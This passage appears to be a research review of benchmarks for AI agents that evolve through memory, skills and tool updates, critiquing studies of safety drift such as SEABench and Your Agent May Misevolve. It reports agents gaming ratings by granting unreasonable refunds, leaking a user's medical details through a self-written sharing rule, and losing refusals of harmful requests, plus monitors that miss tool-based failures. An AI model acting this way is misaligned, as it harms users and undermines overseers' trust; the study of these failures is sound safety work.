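| Terminal-Bench-Evo | Files, commands and permissions | 441 task versions | 43.6% | 21.5% |
| SWE-Chain-Evo | The code of real software projects | 493 steps | 27.9% | 10.0% |
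| PersonaMem-Evo | A simulated user's preferences | 505 questions | 47.3% | 40.0% |

Average step accuracy across the three parts is 39.6%. For terminal tasks and preferences, a chain counts as correct only if the agent gets every step right. For software, chain accuracy is the share of the chain completed before the first failure.

An agent has to succeed several times in a row to complete a chain, so chain scores would be lower even if the changes did no harm. Xu and colleagues nonetheless treat the lower scores as evidence that agents struggle with change. If each terminal step had an independent 43.6% chance of success, an agent would complete a chain of five only 1.6% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, which suggests that some chains are easy throughout and others are hard throughout. A better test of the effect of change would compare altered tasks with unaltered ones of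 equal difficulty. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) offers a way to build such comparisons, using a program that makes coordinated changes to an environment's data and tools. The program produced 200 versions of an online shop.

Xu and colleagues also tried a remedy, EvoMem, which records what changed in the agent's memory and why, instead of keeping only the latest version. It raised average step accuracy by 1.5 points and chain accuracy on the terminal tasks by 6.1. The terminal agent had no lasting memory to begin with, so some of that gain may come from having any memory at all.

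The agent's own equipment can change too. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tests agents while their tools, skills and specialist helper agents change around them. And an agent's memory can get worse even when its base model stays the same. AgingBench, which Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, introduce, measures four ways this can happen:

- **Compression:** the agent shortens its records and loses facts. The measure is the share of facts missing at the end.
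- **Interference:** the fact is still in memory, but similar entries crowd it out. The measure is the fall in accuracy on facts that are still there.
- **Revision:** a fact changes, but the agent gives an old version. The measure is how often this happens.
- **Maintenance:** someone replaces the model that looks after the memory, or makes a similar change, and facts disappear. The measure is the extra loss compared with a run without the change.

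The main experiments cover 50 sessions of generated conversation, in settings such as software planning and personal scheduling. Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems at ten points between sessions 8 and 50, and replaced the model at session 30. Other experiments ran for 200 sessions, and the study has more than 400 runs in all. These are the losses for four of the systems with GPT-6 Luna, where 0 means no loss and 1 means a total loss:

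| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG (searches the full history) | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Self-managed (edits its own notes) | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Consolidating (rewrites a short memory) | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| SimpleMem (extracts facts and searches them) | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Naive RAG keeps everything but often retrieves an outdated fact or one that belongs to someone else. The consolidating memory keeps up with changes but loses nearly every fact that stays the same. Its maintenance loss is close to zero, probably because so few facts remained by then. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the same system lost only 30% of its facts in normal use, but it lost a further 64 percentage points when the model was replaced.

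The benchmark repeats the same questions under three conditions so that developers can find where a failure began and fix it. The agent first searches its own memory, then uses that memory with perfect search, and finally is given the relevant passages from the original conversation. If accuracy rises with perfect search, the agent was failing to find what it had saved. If accuracy rises only with the original passages, the agent had failed to save the information in a usable form. Any errors that remain with the original passages come from how the model uses the evidence.

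Most of the questions ask for a fact directly, which makes memory look better than it is in practice. When the researchers asked for work that depended on the same fact, such as an email to the user's gym, accuracy fell. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, so a user could easily miss the error.

### Closer to real work

*FinEvo-Bench* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents get better at professional work that recurs with different details. Its 120 tasks come from real financial cases and cover 20 kinds of work, such as reviewing a company's accounts or calculating an insurance payout. Each kind has six cases, which share a procedure but need different analysis. Four agents, all using Qwen3.7-Max, worked through the tasks in three random orders. After each task, a grading agent scored the result and explained what was wrong, and the agent being tested could save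 lessons. The controls did the same tasks with their state wiped before each one.

On a 100-point scale, the learning agents scored 9.3 to 19.4 points higher than their controls, and they had 0.12 to 0.44 fewer compliance problems per task. Their score advantage was 6.1 to 8.7 points larger on the last three cases of each kind than on the first three, which is consistent with learning from earlier cases. The automated scores were also close to a financial expert's, differing by 1.6 points on average across 120 reports.

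However, all six cases of a kind share one scoring guide, and the feedback comes from that guide, so the agents may have learned what earns points as well as how to do the work. In one experiment, Claude Code scored 93.7 with skills it had learned from feedback and 86.7 with a fixed skill based on the experts' procedure. Deng and colleagues conclude that continued learning adds value beyond the expert procedure. But only the learned skills drew on feedback from the scoring guide.

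The gains still have value. Employees also learn what their supervisors check, and although the agents improved most in the quality of their reports, their calculations and use of evidence improved too. A second scoring guide, written by other experts and never used for feedback, would show how much of the improvement carries over.

Software work adds another difficulty because an agent's earlier mistakes can affect its later tasks. SWE-Chain-Evo avoids this by inserting the correct code after every step, whatever the agent wrote. SWE-Milestone, the benchmark in the ICML 2026 paper *EvoClaw*, lets the mistakes accumulate. It has 98 development goals from seven software projects. The 12 models tested scored above 80% on isolated tasks but at most 38% in continuous work, and they fully completed only 13% of projects. They could add new features but often broke existing code, and the unresolved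 errors then disrupted later tasks.

Accumulated mistakes may not account for the whole drop. In *SWE-EVO* (2025), each task covers all the changes needed for a new release of a program, but the agent starts from the official code rather than its own. GPT-5.2 still scored only 22.9%, compared with 72.8% on a benchmark of single problems. Larger tasks alone can evidently cause a steep fall, so a careful comparison would give agents the same development goals twice, starting once from correct code and once from their own.

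None of these benchmarks follows a deployed agent with real users. The financial cases and software histories are real, but an automated grader or a set of tests replaces the user. Real users give inconsistent feedback, change what they ask for, and stop using an agent that annoys them.

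## Does an agent stay safe as it evolves, and how is that tested?

A user's feedback can make an agent more useful and less safe at the same time. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal assistant that helped a fictional user, Alice, with family arrangements. After some of this work, it saved a rule to treat her health, financial and insurance details as shareable in tasks involving family coordination unless she indicated otherwise. The rule spared Alice from repeating herself when the assistant made plans with her father. But when she later asked for a note telling a friend, Bob, that she might be late for dinner because of a morning appointment, the assistant told him what kind of medical examination she was having and named the doctor and the clinic.

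Alice did press for detail by asking for the "complete context" of the appointment, but a copy of the assistant with no saved rules handled the same request safely. The rule was useful for the work it came from but did harm when the assistant applied it to a different person.

Safety drift, the decline that an agent's own updates cause, can be written as a comparison. Let $J(A)$ be the share of test tasks on which agent $A$ keeps within the safety limits for that task. If $A_0$ is the agent before its updates and $A_K$ is the agent after $K$ of them, safety has fallen when

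$$J(A_K) < J(A_0)$$

The evolving agent and a control agent that doesn't evolve must both take the same tests before and after the evolving agent changes. Drift differs from memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets an agent to save something harmful. A test for drift can include harmful requests to see whether the agent refuses them, as long as the agent has never learned from any.

### Four places where safety can fall

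The first broad study came out in September 2025 and later appeared at ICLR. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked at four parts of an agent that can change:

| What changed | Main result | Compared with the agent before the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Safety scores fell for every model that trained on data it had generated itself | Yes |
| Memory | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% | Yes |
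| Tools | Agents made or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases, on average across eight models | No |
| Workflow | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% | Yes |

The memory result came from a coding agent that worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it used. The share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Refusals fell by much more, so about half of the requests it no longer refused were still not carried out.

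In the workflow experiment, an automatic method redesigned the agent's procedure to score better on coding problems. Under the new procedure, the agent wrote three answers and chose one. It sometimes chose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could also be the most dangerous.

The tool results are weaker evidence of drift. Each agent created a tool for one task and reused it in a second, where a flaw could matter. There was no comparison agent, so the 65.5% may mean only that these models wrote insecure code. (The study's introduction gives "over 76%", which is the result for the worst model.) In another experiment, the agents had to spot malicious code hidden in public software, and the best of them refused only 7.3% of it. That is a serious weakness, but it is a vulnerability to attack rather than drift, because somebody else planted the code.

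Shao and colleagues also followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds, testing it every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, then dropped sharply. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only ten test questions, but the refund episode in the logs is a believable cause.

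Simple remedies helped only partly. When the researchers told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may start with a different refusal rate.

### A three-point rise over 800 steps

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues reported a much longer experiment in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (April 2026). An agent built on Qwen3-32B saved lessons as it worked through more than 800 steps of harmless web tasks. The researchers periodically gave it a separate set of safety tests. Its unsafe rate rose from about 52% to over 55%.

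One run can't establish a change this small. The safety tests had 657 cases, so each rate has a standard error of about two points, and the difference between two independent rates has a standard error of about 2.7 points. A three-point rise is about 20 cases. Because the agent faced the same cases each time, a case-by-case comparison could be more sensitive. Even then, the rise would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 100 cases had changed their result, counting changes in both directions. The model's settings allowed its answers to vary from run to run, so 100 cases could plausibly change by chance.

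The published result is a single curve with no repeat runs or error bars. Zhao and colleagues argue that the rise is not random because the rate never returned to its starting level. But they compare every later point with the same first measurement, so if that measurement happened to be low, the whole curve would seem to have risen.

The shorter experiments are more convincing. Seven models were given a fixed memory built from harmless tasks, then run through three sets of safety tests. The unsafe rate rose in all 21 comparisons, by 1.8 to 14 points. The comparisons share tests and memories, so they aren't independent, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent rise.

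The content of the lessons an agent saves in memory seems to make it less safe. On 100 harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o's unsafe rate rose from 37% to 51% when it could use its saved lessons. The rate was 38% when the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. People who reviewed the individual failures found that most of the lessons involved covered how to complete tasks, with little about when to stop.

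Some of the rise reflects greater competence. In a minority of cases, the saved lessons mainly fixed the format of the agent's answer, so it could finish a harmful task it would otherwise have failed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this accounted for 39% of the new safety failures on household tasks. A score that counts completed harmful tasks can't distinguish an agent that has become less cautious from one that has become more capable.

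Saving examples of refusals reduced the harm, but the agent then did worse on harmless work. A safety test should therefore also include harmless requests, because otherwise an agent that refuses everything will get a perfect score.

### SEABench and the search for failures

SEABench, the September 2026 benchmark that includes Alice's assistant, gives each agent a workspace of 89 linked files, such as emails, calendars and bank records. In each of its 48 task sequences, the agent first does five ordinary tasks and may update itself after feedback. The tester then freezes the updates and gives the agent five safety tests, each of which it can complete without doing harm. A control agent that doesn't evolve takes the same tests.

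An agent may write its updates in only one of three places per sequence:

- **Controller files** hold its general operating rules.
- **Memory** determines what it keeps, shortens and looks up.
- **Tools and skills** are programs and procedures that it can reuse.

Das and colleagues ran 720 safety tests across three models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna). The evolved agents failed 316 of them, or 43.9%, and the controls failed none. The evolved agents were also more useful, completing 47.2% of the test tasks against 35.7% for the controls. They failed safety tests most often when the updates were in tools and skills (55.8%), followed by controller files (38.8%) and memory (37.1%).

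The gap between 316 and zero partly reflects how the researchers chose the tests, which nearly required a zero for the controls. They kept only safety tests that the non-evolving agent had passed in a first trial. An automated process then rewrote each test up to five times to find a version that the evolved agent failed and the control passed.

Such a search can find a difference between two agents even when they are identical. Suppose each agent fails a quarter of all tests at random. On any one attempt, there is a 19% chance that the first agent fails and the second passes, so a tester who can try six versions of the test has a 71% chance of finding at least one such case. Real failures are less random than this, and Das and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each failure could be traced to a saved update, which should remove some coincidences. Still, readers can't tell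 from the headline gap how much of the difference comes from learning.

The figures for every version the search tried are more informative:

| Result | Number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Both agents failed | 591 |
| Only the evolved agent failed | 514 |
| Only the control failed | 242 |
| Neither failed | 2,088 |
| Total | 3,435 |

The evolved agents failed 1,105 times (32.2%) and the controls 833 times (24.3%). In 242 cases only the control failed, which gives a rough idea of how often the two agents differ for reasons unrelated to harmful updates. In 514 cases only the evolved agent failed. That is more than twice as many, which is good evidence that the updates did some harm.

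Yet the eight-point difference doesn't estimate how often drift occurs in normal use, because the tests began as situations likely to expose a bad update and each rewrite was meant to make the evolved agent fail. The study's very small p-values were also calculated as if several versions of one test were independent. To estimate prevalence, a tester would need to draw tasks from ordinary work, fix them in advance, and count every result.

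SEABench is better suited to finding failures and testing safeguards against them. With Kimi K2.5, a monitor that read the agent's written reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures linked to controller files and memory, but only 55% of those linked to tools and skills. The fault can be in a tool's own code, so that the agent's reasoning shows no sign of it.

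### When the stream includes harmful requests

Some users will also ask deployed agents for harmful things. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) studies whether harm from such requests can return in later, innocent work. Its test system, SkillMisevo-Gym, wipes everything between tasks except the agent's library of saved skills, so any lasting effect must come through the library. After the last update, the agent starts a new session with three harmless tasks.

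The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods. All 21 saved at least one unsafe skill, 19 retrieved one in a new session, and 15 caused harm in that session. With a second automated judge, the last figure was 14. The learning stream included harmful requests, so these results don't reflect drift alone. When the researchers replaced those requests with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. But in a separate experiment with two combinations, harm was already at 16% with no harmful requests in the stream, so the low average may not hold for every agent.

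Mao and colleagues also built a safeguard called SafeEvolve. When the agent writes a skill, one model looks for unsafe parts and another may delete or narrow them, but can't add anything. When the agent later looks for a skill, the system ranks the candidates by usefulness minus risk and retires any that it has linked to repeated harm. The researchers tested it on one agent, OpenClaw, with two learning methods:

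| Safeguard | Harm in new session | Harmless tasks completed in new session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness checks only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP (protects useful steps) | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve made the agent much safer but reduced its useful work by 12.7 points in the new session. Surprisingly, the version in the second row, which filtered skills by usefulness alone, removed most of the harm and also completed far more tasks, so much of the benefit may come from keeping a tidier library. Each percentage is based on 150 tasks, and SafeEvolve and SafeEvolve-UP differ by only two harmful results.

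### A proposed standard

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2 October 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, proposes a fuller way to test for drift. It would test attacks and ordinary learning on separate tracks. The ordinary track would include successes, failures, refusals and corrections, but no malicious participant. The safety probes and the rules about what the agent may do would stay fixed while the agent changes. This setup can show that no drift occurred.

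One of their measures compares the agent's decisions over time. If $b(A)$ is the list of decisions that agent $A$ makes on the fixed probes, and $d$ is a measure of distance chosen in advance, then

$$\text{Boundary drift}_t = d\bigl(b(A_0), b(A_t)\bigr)$$

Suppose the office assistant faces 20 probes about when to ask permission. After a month it has stopped asking in five cases and started asking in one. If $d$ counts changed decisions, the drift is 6. The number gives only the amount of change, so the tester must check the individual probes to see whether the agent became more or less careful. (Despite its name, boundary drift can therefore be an improvement.)

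Chen and colleagues also want testers to record updates that the agent considered and rejected. Two agents might end the month with equally safe rules, even though one never proposed a dangerous update and the other proposed 30 that a filter caught. The second agent depends much more on its filter, but testers couldn't tell that from its final state.

The last part of the proposal tests whether repairs last. If a developer deletes Alice's sharing rule, a summary or skill based on it may remain, or the assistant may write the rule again after similar feedback. The tester should check for copies, let the agent resume learning for a fixed number of updates, and repeat the probes. Chen and colleagues found little evidence of this kind in existing work. They present their measures as proposals, and other researchers have not yet shown that the measures predict harm in real use.

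### When to test again

Fang and colleagues' Endure law covers every modification, but running a full set of safety tests after every saved note could easily take more computation than the agent's work. Testing on a fixed schedule takes less, but the customer-service agent could then follow one bad lesson for up to ten rounds before the next test.

A sensible compromise would be to run a short set of probes before each update takes effect and reserve the full set for updates that add a tool, change the base model, or widen what the agent may share or do without asking. Developers would still need to run the full set at intervals, because small changes can add up. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* recommends independent tests that cover both the behaviour an update should change and the behaviour it should leave alone. It also recommends limiting the size of each edit and keeping old versions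 so that developers can restore them.

Short tests can miss failures. If an agent passes all 50 probes in a test, its true failure rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 6%. That may be tolerable for formatting errors but not for sending medical details to the wrong person.

The law offers another answer to the question of when to retest. Fang and colleagues claim that the EU's AI Act assumes static models, but the text of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) does not support this. Its definition of an AI system, in Article 3, includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Two other provisions of the 2024 text deal directly with high-risk systems that continue to learn:

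- **Article 15(4)** requires developers to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs.
- **Article 43(4)** requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

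Recital 155 adds that monitoring after a system goes on the market should help providers deal with risks from continued learning.

Fang and colleagues make a stronger case about the practical difficulty. A provider can state in advance that an assistant will save procedures for expense reports, but it can't list every rule the assistant will write. It could instead set limits, for example that no update may widen what the assistant shares. Regulators would have to decide whether such limits count as changes determined in advance. Article 15(4) is also narrower than safety drift, because it concerns biased feedback loops and would not clearly cover Alice's sharing rule.

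Regulators have not yet had to apply these provisions. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline, these obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An assistant that only prepares expense reports would probably not count as high-risk, so its developer would have to decide when to retest it.
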